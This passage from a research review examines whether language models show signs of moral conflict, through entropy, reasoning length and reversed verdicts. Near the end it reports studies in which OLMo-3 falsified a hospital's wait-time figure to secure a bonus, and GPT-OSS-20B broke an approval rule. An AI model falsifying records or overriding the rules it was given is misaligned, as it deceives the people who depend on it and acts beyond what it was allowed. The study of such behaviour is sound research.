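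Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain using dropout, which randomly disables some of a network's connections. Developers normally apply dropout only during training, but the researchers kept it on while the models answered, disabling 5 or 10 percent of the connections in the layers that control which parts of the text a model attends to. Total entropy rose, almost entirely because D rose, while the average entropy within a scenario barely changed. At the 10 percent rate, 24 of the 32 models also moved closer to human preferences. Qwen3-8B, for instance, had tended to save the smaller group but shifted towards saving the larger one.

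The researchers' breakdown supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to people. On average, dropout did not make models less sure of individual dilemmas, and the models whose within-scenario entropy rose most were not reliably the ones that improved. Instead, the models' answers varied more from one scenario to the next. Some models may have been favouring a case number regardless of who would die, and dropout may have weakened that tendency. Alternatively, if each scenario received its own random pattern of disabled connections, some of the added variation could be noise that the calculation attributes to the scenarios.

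### Uncertainty and changed verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured entropy on conflicts that people had actually described, which are messier than runaway trolleys. The forum they drew on was r/AmItheAsshole, on the website Reddit, where people recount a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts from the first three months of 2025 to limit overlap with the models' training data. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

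To estimate entropy, they took a random 200 of the posts and asked each model for a verdict 15 times. With p_k as the share of answers giving verdict k, their measure is

NE = −(1 / log 5) Σ p_k log p_k.

Dividing by log 5 makes the maximum 1, which a model reaches only by spreading its answers evenly over all five verdicts. An even split between two verdicts scores 0.43, and a single dissenting answer out of 15 scores 0.15.

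| Model | Mean normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 |

DeepSeek V3's average is about what a model would score if it gave one dissenting answer on every post, and GPT-4.1's is what a model would score if it did so on somewhat more than a quarter of the posts. In a separate check with three runs per post, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96.1 percent of posts and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 percent.

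These figures are low partly because the temperature was 0.4, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model's verdict is a single token with an 80–20 split at temperature 1, the split becomes about 97–3 at 0.4, and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.20 bits. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so the two sets of entropies are not comparable.

The researchers also tested whether entropy predicts which verdicts will change when someone rewrites the post. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted a flip whenever the verdict on a rewritten post differed from run 1. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer to rely on because they use separate runs to measure entropy and flips.

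Some of this relationship would appear even if nobody rewrote the posts, because a model that gives one of two verdicts with probability p will give different verdicts on two runs of the same post with probability 2p(1 − p). The table below compares that probability with the flip rates that van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated, assuming only two possible verdicts.

| Normalized entropy | Implied split | Expected disagreement between two runs on the same post | Estimated flip rate after rewriting |
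|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 98–2 | about 3% | 15–25% |
| 0.4 | about 65–35 | about 45% | 35–55% |

Random inconsistency alone would produce roughly the observed flip rate on the uncertain posts, so the rewriting may have had no effect there. On the posts where models seemed sure, rewriting changed far more verdicts than chance would have. Low entropy on one version of a post is therefore weak evidence that a model has a settled view. For the same reason, the unstable model's entropy of 0.29 bits did not show that it had one.

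Flips were also most common when a model had initially blamed no one (54.0 percent) or everyone (50.6 percent), and rare when it had blamed the other party (8.9 percent). The researchers take this as a sign that the fragile cases are morally ambiguous. That is plausible, but the grouping relies on the models' own verdicts, and nobody independently rated how much conflict each post contained.

### Matched versions of the same dilemma

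Few studies give models both conflict and no-conflict versions of the same dilemma. Wu and Deng (2025) did so in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, though they mainly studied whether being observed changes models' verdicts. They used 12 stories from earlier psychological research, each in four versions. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research that uses this design, the versions differ in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action and in whether the action's benefits are greater or smaller than its costs.

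In one story, a guerrilla group will behead a journalist unless the government pays a ransom, and the reader is the president. In two versions, the reader decides whether to veto the payment, and the norm forbids a veto because the journalist would die. The case is high-conflict if the group would spend the money on weapons that will kill many people, because the consequences then favour the veto. It is low-conflict if the group would spend the money on food for its families, because the consequences then oppose the veto too. In the other two versions, the reader decides whether to approve the payment, which the norm requires. These are again high-conflict if the money would buy weapons and low-conflict if it would buy food.

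The models answered "yes" or "no" and rated their certainty from 1 to 7, much as people did in Białek and De Neys's study. Wu and Deng did not test whether certainty falls when the norm and the consequences conflict, but their published averages can be used to compare the two kinds of dilemma. The table gives the averages for models that were told nobody was watching.

| Model | Action forbidden, conflict | Action forbidden, no conflict | Action required, conflict | Action required, no conflict | Average change with conflict |
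|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 3.97 | 3.15 | 5.14 | 4.92 | +0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 6.07 | 6.07 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.00 | 5.75 | 6.08 | 6.08 | +0.13 |

People who answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma were 0.63 points less confident when there was a conflict. Qwen-1.5-14B can be compared in the same way because it answered "no" every time the norm forbade the action, and it was 0.82 points more certain when there was a conflict. Llama3-8B, which also nearly always answered "no" to these versions, was equally certain with and without conflict. In the three other conditions that Wu and Deng ran, some of which had two copies of a model decide together, the largest drop in certainty was 0.17 points.

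The models' stated certainty did vary with the norm. All three were at least as certain when the norm required the action as when it forbade it, and for Qwen-1.5-14B the gap was more than a point. One reason may be that the models gave little or no weight to consequences. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimated sensitivity to consequences in the unobserved condition was 0, 0.05 and 0. A model that ignores what the ransom will buy faces no conflict between consequences and the norm, so the lack of a drop in these models' certainty does not show that a model sensitive to both would stay as certain.

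The effective sample is also smaller than the number of responses. Wu and Deng gave each dilemma to a model ten times, but at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Almost every acceptance rate in the single-agent conditions is a multiple of one twelfth, as expected if the ten repeats agreed. Each average therefore rests on about 12 independent judgments rather than 120, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

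Kim's (2026) *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* uses 60 scenarios graded into five levels of conflict. Such a series could test whether models weigh the considerations, but Kim used entropy to predict when answers would stop dealing coherently with the conflict, and did not report whether entropy rises with the level of conflict. Three trained raters judged which answers had broken down in this way, and they agreed little more than chance would predict. Kim also measured entropy per token across whole responses. This measure rises whenever a reply can be phrased in many ways, even if all of them recommend the same thing.

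### Token probability, repeated answers and stated confidence

Each way of measuring confidence picks up something besides uncertainty about the dilemma, and post-training can affect each one differently.

| Measure | What it records | What else changes it | How post-training could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How strongly the model leans towards each verdict word | Option labels, their order, words the experimenter supplies | Makes rewarded verdicts likelier, or moves probability onto refusals |
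| Repeated answers | How often the model gives each verdict | Temperature, number of samples, how researchers count refusals | The same changes, which temperature can then hide or exaggerate |
| Stated confidence | The rating the model writes | The rating scale, and the verdict already written | Teaches the model to sound sure or modest, possibly without changing its verdicts |

Token probability is the most direct measure of the three, but it is easy to misread when a model is likely to refuse. Kwon and colleagues' models gave "1" and "2" a combined probability of about 0.98, but only after the researchers had supplied the word "Case". The figure doesn't show whether the models would have chosen either option if they had begun their own answers. When a refusal is likely, the ratio between "yes" and "no" describes only the small probability that remains.

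At temperature 0, a model with a 51–49 preference gives the same verdict almost every time, so repeated answers make it look as decided as a model with a 99–1 preference.

Wu and Deng asked models to state their confidence in a format such as "Yes-5", so the models gave the rating after choosing an answer. Llama3-8B's average ratings stayed between 6.00 and 6.50 whether or not anyone was watching, which could mean that it was confident in every answer or that it had learned to give high numbers.

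There is little evidence about how post-training affects confidence on dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues' hypothesis came from comparing different models, not the same model at different stages of training. The distractors paper compares models before and after instruction training. That training seemed to make Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B more sensitive to irrelevant stories, such as one about a bad smell, but the pattern did not hold for every model family. Such sensitivity is also not the same as uncertainty about a dilemma.

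Wu and Deng used models whose weights are public, so a sharper test is possible. Researchers could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the same 48 dilemmas, under several wordings, in both the base and post-trained versions of a model. If conflict lowered confidence only after post-training, the most likely cause would be learned behaviour. Learning to act like a thoughtful assistant could not explain a drop that was already present in the base model.

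## Length of reasoning as a sign of conflict

People often take longer to answer when a dilemma creates conflict, and a reasoning model might likewise write a longer trace. But human response time seems to depend on how evenly matched the two options are, and a dilemma can involve serious conflict even when one option is clearly stronger. Several studies have found that the length of models' reasoning correlates with human response times, but none used sacrificial dilemmas.

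### Response times in people

On Greene's account, conflict should slow people down, because they have to settle the disagreement between aversion and reasoning before answering. Dilemmas that provoke the strongest aversion should therefore take the longest. According to Greene and his colleagues, aversion is strongest when someone uses their own muscles to cause a harm they intend. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, the reader must decide whether to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. In the lever version, the reader would not touch the victim, whose death would be a side effect.

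Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested this prediction on 189 students. Each student read 20 dilemmas about harming a few to benefit many. The text scrolled up the screen at a fixed pace, so fast and slow readers started deciding at the same moment. Some students had unlimited time to decide, and others had about six seconds.

The researchers first sorted the dilemmas by how students responded. Students were slow and divided on high-conflict dilemmas, such as the crying baby case, and quick and mostly in agreement on low-conflict ones. Moderate-conflict dilemmas fell in between. With unlimited time, students took about 7.0 seconds on average to answer the high-conflict dilemmas. They took 6.6 seconds on moderate-conflict dilemmas where most said "no" and 4.6 seconds where most said "yes". The corresponding times for low-conflict dilemmas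 were 3.4 and 4.5 seconds.

The high-conflict dilemmas were slowest by definition, so the averages below are for all 20 dilemmas, grouped by the share of students who said "yes" rather than by speed. They come from the times that Cummins and Cummins published for each dilemma.

| Students answering "yes" | Number of dilemmas | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 3–15% | 4 | 3.4 seconds |
| 28–52% | 7 | 6.7 seconds |
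| 62–68% | 5 | 5.2 seconds |
| 75–85% | 4 | 4.8 seconds |

Students were still slowest on the dilemmas that divided them. The lever version of the trolley case was not one of these, although its content makes it high-conflict. Students answered it in 4.2 seconds, 80 percent said "yes", and Cummins and Cummins classed it as low-conflict.

They then sorted some of the dilemmas into five that involved intended harm by personal force and five that involved neither intended harm nor personal force. Students answered the first five in 4.33 seconds on average and the others in 6.19, although Greene's account implies that the first five should take longer. The time limit narrowed the gap without reversing it, and two further experiments found smaller differences in the same direction. Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, found the same pattern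 in 53 students, who took 8.8 seconds over footbridge-type dilemmas and 10.4 over trolley-type ones when they had no time limit.

Some evidence fits Greene's account. When Cummins and Cummins had 65 students answer within six seconds and then again at their own pace, the second answers shifted towards the sacrifice only on the high-conflict dilemmas. But findings on time pressure are mixed. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues found that an eight-second limit made no detectable difference to verdicts, and they cite other experiments in which hurried people made more utilitarian choices.

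### Evenly matched tendencies

Baron and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, proposed a simpler explanation that does not require one answer to be intuitive and the other reflective. Each person has some tendency to accept sacrifices, and each dilemma is more or less hard to accept. The Rasch model, which comes from the scoring of ability tests, combines the two. If a is the person's tendency and d is the dilemma's difficulty, then

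P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

When a equals d, the person is equally likely to give either answer. If a is 2 greater than d, the probability of "yes" is about 0.88, and if a is 2 less than d, it is about 0.12. Baron and colleagues applied the model to five existing data sets and found that response time was longest when a and d matched. "Yes" and "no" took equally long at that point, but otherwise the less probable answer took longer.

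This explains why people who approve of pushing the man off the footbridge usually take longer than people who oppose it. Most people refuse, so approval is the less likely answer. On a dilemma where most people accept the sacrifice, the same model predicts slower refusals. Slow utilitarian answers are therefore weak evidence that utilitarian judgment in particular needs deliberation.

The model may also explain the odd result in Cummins and Cummins's content-based sorting. The five dilemmas with intended, forceful harm drew lopsided answers: 15 percent of people said "yes" to the footbridge case, for example, and 85 percent to a case about a bomb. On average, the share saying "yes" was 28 points from an even split for these dilemmas and 13 points for the other five. If a group's split roughly reflects how evenly matched the tendencies are within each member, people should answer the first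 five dilemmas faster. That assumption is imperfect, since a divided group can contain people who are each quite sure.

On this account, a quick answer can still involve conflict. In the footbridge dilemma, someone may want to save the five people and still refuse at once, because the aversion to pushing the man is much stronger. In Flanigan and Si's terms, response time would depend on κ, the margin between the options, and not on r, the amount at stake. The model would even predict a slow choice between running over a plastic bag and an old sandwich, though the choice would presumably trouble nobody.

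### A judgment with no correct answer

Of the studies that compare people's response times with the length of models' reasoning, Davidson's comes closest to a moral dilemma. He showed 1,854 American adults a hate speech policy modelled on X's and asked each of them to judge 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Six reasoning models, three closed (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) and three open, judged the same pairs. Companies that hide the full reasoning trace still report how many tokens it contained, so Davidson could measure the length of the reasoning itself rather than of a summary.

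The posts varied at random in slur, topic, the author's apparent race and gender, and number of replies and likes. Davidson expected a difference in slurs to settle most comparisons quickly. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 percent longer than on other pairs, and models wrote between 51 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306 percent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning tokens.

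He also had three people code 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95 percent of cases when the slurs matched and 78 percent when they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs matched. This supports his explanation that the reasoning is longer because the model consults secondary features when the main one doesn't settle the choice.

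The correlation between the time people took and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 across single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over the 28 possible combinations of slurs. The table gives the figures for groupings in between. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given how much people's times vary for reasons unrelated to the posts.

| Pairs grouped by | Number of groups | Correlation with human time | Noise ceiling |
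|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single decisions) | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

The single-decision figure is low mainly because one person's time on one pair also depends on reading speed, distraction and the time it takes to click. All the features that Davidson varied, taken separately, explain only about 6.6 percent of the variation in people's times. A measure that captured their effects perfectly would therefore correlate at about 0.26 (the square root of 0.066) with single decisions. Averaging over many people cancels much of this noise.

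Averaging alone does not raise the correlation. When Davidson put pairs into groups of the same size at random, the correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Random groups all have about the same average difficulty, which leaves little for trace length to predict. The higher correlations appear only when the pairs in a group share features that make the choice easy or hard. Trace length is therefore good at predicting which kinds of comparison slow people down, but not how long a given person will spend on a given pair.

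Unlike the trolley case, a pair of posts with the same slur is hard to judge because the most important consideration supports neither answer. It also doesn't require breaking a moral rule to reach a better outcome, since the same policy applies to both posts. The results still show that trace length can vary with the difficulty of a judgment that has no correct answer, which earlier studies had not established.

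### Problems with correct answers

The parallel between the number of tokens a model generates and the time a person takes first drew wide attention in 2025, when de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem with correct answers. They counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the computer it runs on than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. For both people and models, arithmetic was the least demanding. The most demanding were puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and reached 0.97 across the averages for the different kinds. As in Davidson's study, the higher figure comes from comparing group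 averages, here only seven.

Longer problems take longer to read, which can create a correlation unrelated to reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of text length from both people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning. The 120 participants chose which of two events better explained what happened between the start and end of a short story. Text length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with their times. With its effect removed, the seven reasoning models still had correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 with those times. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, and the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) was not statistically reliable. Some of the parallel may therefore come from ordinary text generation. An experiment on the trolley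 pair would at least avoid the reading problem, because swapping the numbers barely changes the length of the text.

If trace length reflected effort as response time does, changing how much a model reasons might strengthen or weaken its match with people. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two of OpenAI's open models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks. The match with human response times was almost identical at all three settings. But the settings hardly changed the length of the traces, especially in arithmetic, so the match had little reason to change. The Bayes factors were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times likelier if effort made no difference than if it did. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting caps the length of the trace, while training determines how a model divides its tokens between easy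 and hard problems.

The parallel between people and models does not hold when they get a problem wrong. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the grid puzzle data by comparing attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts were about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The estimates pointed the same way for a set of questions about everyday causes, but the results were less clear for a task about relations between items, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

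Wang distinguishes noticing that a problem is hard, which both people and models seem to do, from deciding how much more work to put into it. People sometimes give up early. Among failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the quickest quarter involved a median of 16 edits to the grid, against 79 for the slowest quarter. Models more often kept writing without making progress. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so comparing successes with failures mostly means comparing different models.

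Nobody can succeed or fail at a moral dilemma in this sense, but the same two habits could affect the signs of conflict. A person who finds a dilemma unbearable might answer quickly to be done with it, so a short response time could hide a conflict. A model might write a long trace because it keeps restating the case and doesn't know when to stop. In both cases, length would be a poor measure of how strongly the considerations competed.

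### Whether length is learned from examples

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the whole parallel may be a product of training. Developers have trained reasoning models on data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, so a model could learn to write more when a problem looks hard without doing more of the work it requires. They varied the length of the reasoning trace in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in one condition removing it entirely, and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit ones.

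The arithmetic example came from 12 problems and does not seem to generalise. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums in several ways, such as two numbers against three, and the harder sums produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. The accuracy result is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that much of the text in these traces was unnecessary for reaching the answer. Length can still be informative, though, because a model that writes more than it needs for an easy sum may write even more for a hard one.

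Davidson replies that developers train reasoning models only partly by imitation. Many models also learn by reinforcement, where a program rewards correct solutions, mainly on problems with checkable answers. His task had no correct answer, the posts were of similar length, and he fixed the difficulty of each pair in advance. A model is unlikely to have memorised how much to write about these posts.

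Earlier work that Hu and Wang describe also counts against the idea that imitating long solutions to hard problems is enough to make the length of models' reasoning track human response times. When developers trained smaller models to copy the reasoning traces of models that had learned by reinforcement, the copies matched human times much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models.

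These replies address the claim that models merely reproduce lengths from their examples, but they don't rule out a general habit of reasoning longer about ambiguous cases, which Davidson allows for. He adds that such a habit would not make length any less informative about which decisions are difficult. That is fair for his purpose of finding posts that a human moderator should check. It doesn't help with moral conflict, because the difficulty explanation predicts such a habit. Davidson proposes a controlled comparison between versions of one base model trained with and without reinforcement, which would show where the habit comes from but not which features of a dilemma trigger it.

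### Conflict or difficulty

Current evidence suggests that a longer trace means a model treats a case as a close call, but the length does not show why the case is close. Studies of people suggest the same limit, since response time seems to peak when two tendencies are equally strong, whatever produces them. Traces of equal length on two cases would not show that the model missed a conflict either, because the stronger consideration may have quickly outweighed the weaker one. Separately, the text of a trace may not reflect the decision at all.

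Some of the data needed for a better test already exist. Davidson varied every feature of the posts independently, so in some pairs one post must have the worse slur while the other has more likes and an approving reply. In other pairs, one post is worse in all three respects. Comparing trace lengths for these two sets, with the gap between the slurs held constant, would show whether a model reasons for longer when the considerations conflict. If the model decides by the slur alone, the lengths should be the same.

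For sacrificial dilemmas, an experimenter could compare the original trolley case with a tie, in which a trolley approaches a fork and the reader must choose between two tracks with five people on each. Both cases might produce long traces. Adding a sixth person to one side of the tie should make the choice easy and shorten the trace sharply, because the number of lives is the only consideration. Adding a sixth person to the main track in the original case should shorten the trace much less, because pulling the lever would still break the rule against killing. A model that writes at length about anything resembling a trolley problem would produce long traces in all four cases.

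## Reversals of an initial verdict during reasoning

Someone facing the trolley case might decide against pulling the lever, think about the five people again and pull it after all. Such a reversal would be stronger evidence of conflict than a long pause, because the person would have accepted each answer in turn. People sometimes reverse their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas, in both directions. Switching on a model's reasoning changes few verdicts, mostly on questions where different models also disagree. Models often re-examine a verdict, but it is much less clear how often they reverse one.

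### First and second answers in people

On a common reading of Greene's account, people who accept a sacrifice first feel an urge to refuse and then overrule it. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) describes the two-response method psychologists use to test this. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, under a strict deadline and while doing a memory task like the one in Białek and De Neys's experiments. They then answer again after thinking for as long as they like.

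Bago and De Neys (2019) reported four studies of this kind in *The intuitive greater good*. In one dilemma, water is about to reach 12 people on the upper level of a damaged submarine. The respondent can redirect it to the lower level, where it would kill the respondent's brother and three others. Across the studies, the vast majority of people whose final answer was "yes" had already given that answer initially, under the deadline.

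Final "no" answers were about as stable. According to *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture slides that reworks the published results, 84.2 percent of them had been "no" from the start, within half a percentage point of the rate for "yes". About one final answer in six was therefore a reversal. In the first study, 30.7 percent of final "no" answers had begun as "yes", while a smaller share of final "yes" answers had begun as "no". Most participants in that study accepted the sacrifice, so a few people who switched could make up a large part of the small group that ended at "no".

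Participants in a two-response study might repeat their first answer just to look consistent. To check, Bago and De Neys compared their final answers with those of people who answered only once. Participants accepted the sacrifice in 84.5 percent of the final answers, compared with 85.4 percent among people who answered once. The similarity is reassuring, but if intuition and deliberation produce similar totals anyway, sticking to a first answer would hardly change the total.

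A deadline also can't guarantee that the first answer is purely intuitive. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, points out that time limits in such research are often five or ten seconds, and that people can start deliberating while they read the instructions. The memory task makes early deliberation harder, but if someone changed their mind in the first few seconds, the change still wouldn't show in their answers.

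Some studies report only how a group's answers shift. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave the standard trolley dilemma to 119 female undergraduates in Japan. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9 percent for intuitive judgments, 43.7 percent after deliberation and 37.0 percent after a group discussion. These shares equal 63, 52 and 44 of the 119 students, so the same students apparently answered each time, and at least 11 abandoned the utilitarian answer after deliberating. The corrective reading predicts the opposite. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment that put some people under time pressure and made others wait. Utilitarian answers made up 48.6 percent of judgments under time pressure and 45.3 percent after a wait, which was not a significant difference. This comparison can't count reversals, because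 equal numbers of people switching in each direction would leave the total unchanged.

Mouse tracking can detect changes that happen before a person gives any answer. Software records the cursor's path to the chosen option, on the assumption that the path bends towards a rejected option that attracted the person. Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, used the technique to test the idea that people first reach an emotional verdict, which deliberation may then override. He thought earlier methods were too coarse to test this. If the idea is right, people who end at "yes" should first head towards "no" and then turn round. A path that only bends towards "no" is weaker evidence. It suggests that the other answer had some attraction, as in Białek and De Neys's 2016 experiments, but not that the person ever favoured it.

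### Three ways to look for a reversal in a model

A model normally gives one final verdict, so a researcher looking for a reversal must also obtain an earlier one. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What the researcher compares | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Switch reasoning off and on | Final verdicts from separate runs | Misses a verdict that changes and changes back within one trace; can mistake random variation between runs for a reversal |
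| Force an answer partway through the trace | Verdicts at different points in the reasoning | Misses changes between those points; the interruption may itself alter the verdict |
| Read the trace | Verdicts the model writes down as it reasons | Misses changes that the model never puts into words; can mistake a phrase like "wait" for a change |

Comparing a model's answers with reasoning off and on only loosely resembles the two-response method. A person who answers twice remembers the first answer and may revise it, but a model's two runs are independent, so the run with reasoning has no earlier answer to revise. The comparison shows that reasoning led to a different verdict, not that the model held one view and then abandoned it.

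### Verdicts with reasoning off and on

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models' majority verdicts on 100 scenarios with reasoning off and at a light reasoning setting. Each model answered every scenario three times in each setting. The models also had to choose the ethical framework they were applying from a list that included utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics.

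| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Self-labelled framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The models did very different amounts of reasoning. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so its single changed verdict is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that switches reasoning off, so Madur compared its minimal and low reasoning settings. Longer reasoning did not always mean more changes. GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with far fewer tokens than Gemini used to change one.

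Some of the changes may be noise. Madur ran each model three times on each scenario in each mode, and the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Suppose a model varies on seven scenarios because it is evenly split on them. Three coin flips agree a quarter of the time, so the model is probably evenly split on about nine scenarios, including about two where its three answers happened to match. Two majority votes would differ on four or five of those nine. For the noisiest models, chance could therefore explain a good part of the changed verdicts.

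The framework labels need even more caution. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the rationale more often than the verdict. But the labels also varied more than the verdicts between identical runs, differing on 4 to 22 scenarios, and they have more ways to change because there are six labels and only two verdicts. Reasoning also did not shift the models' labels in a common direction. DeepSeek's utilitarian labels rose from 43 to 48 percent, GPT-5.5's utilitarian and deontological labels both rose slightly, and the other three models barely moved. None of the shifts was statistically significant.

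### The 21 disputed scenarios

With reasoning off, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the scenarios, and at least one disagreed on the other 21. Madur found that those 21 were mostly questions that philosophers also dispute, such as variants of the footbridge case, torture to find a ticking bomb, and gene editing of human embryos. The original trolley case was not among the 21 because all five models approved of pulling the lever.

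In the published counts, the five models changed 25 verdicts: 21 in the 105 pairings of a model with a disputed scenario (20 percent), and 4 in the 395 pairings with an undisputed scenario (1 percent).

This is consistent with conflict making verdicts easier to reverse, but it has a simpler explanation. A model that is almost equally likely to give either verdict is more likely both to disagree with other models and to change its answer by chance. As with people, disagreement between models also doesn't show that any one of them is internally conflicted.

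Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed with reasoning off and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur treats this as only suggestive, because the result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. There is also reason for doubt because Madur chose the disputed scenarios based on the models' disagreement in one set of runs. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk in any second set. Likewise, agreement could not rise on the undisputed scenarios, because they were the ones on which the models already agreed.

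The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 100 scenarios include ten pairs of paraphrases and ten trios that differ only in details such as a person's nationality. That leaves 70 distinct cases. Only 15 are trolley-style problems.

### Answers forced partway through

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, studied situations in which a model has an incentive to do something wrong. In one, the model plays Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. Emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average, but the hospital will receive a bonus that pays for Dana's job if the average is below 30. When asked as an outsider what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct said she should report the true average. When asked to act as Dana, it falsified the wait time in 20 of 32 runs.

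In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson required the model to reason about what was at stake before acting and forced an answer after at most 512 tokens. OLMo-3 had finished reasoning by then in only 8 percent of runs, so Reblitz-Richardson let it continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios. Its decision changed in four of them, three of which involved harm to a third party, and the changes went in both directions.

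With so few scenarios, the result is compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from about 7 to 52 percent. It also doesn't show that the model had settled on a verdict before it began to reason, because 512 tokens is several paragraphs, and the verdict could have reversed more than once within them.

A comparison with a neutral task gives better evidence that the reasoning affected the choice. In some runs, the model restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with the same 512-token limit. Reasoning about the stakes lowered OLMo-3's probability of choosing the wrongful option by 0.077 compared with restating. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which usually finished within the limit, the difference was 0.350. The content of the text therefore mattered, which counts against the idea that such reasoning has no effect on the choice. For OLMo-3, however, opening the restatement with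 a sentence that named the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. Cutting the restatement short also raised the probability of the wrongful option by 0.034, so forcing an answer can affect the decision it is meant to reveal.

Reblitz-Richardson built another set of scenarios that comes closer to a high-conflict dilemma. In each, a written rule requires approval before anyone acts, but waiting will cause a loss to someone who isn't present. The model can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered once without reasoning and once after reasoning at its default level. The table shows how its choices changed on the 258 scenarios where both answers could be read.

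| Choice without reasoning | Followed the rule after reasoning | Contacted the approver after reasoning | Broke the rule after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 15 | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| Contact the approver | 27 | 55 | 9 | 91 |
| Break the rule | 42 | 44 | 54 | 140 |
| Total | 84 | 109 | 65 | 258 |

The model kept its initial choice on 124 scenarios (48 percent). On 44 (17 percent), it reversed its verdict, switching between following the rule and breaking it. The other 90 changes were to or from contacting the approver. In 42 of the 44 reversals, the model switched from breaking the rule to following it, even though following it let the loss happen.

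Part of this shift could come from how Reblitz-Richardson obtained the answers. The model had to pick a letter immediately when it did not reason, but answered normally after reasoning. In a separate check, immediate letters matched the model's normal answers only 69 percent of the time, or 77 percent when the amount of reasoning was the same. But random mismatches would shift about as many verdicts in each direction, so they poorly explain a split of 42 to 2.

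If answers without reasoning are the model's counterpart to intuition, the change runs opposite to Greene's pairing. GPT-OSS-20B was more likely to protect the absent person when it answered without reasoning, and more likely to obey the rule when it reasoned. The students in Hashimoto and colleagues' study also became less utilitarian as they deliberated. But the rule here is an approval procedure, which is very different from a prohibition on killing, and the model may simply have learned to give written instructions more weight when it reasons.

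### Reconsideration and early commitment in the trace

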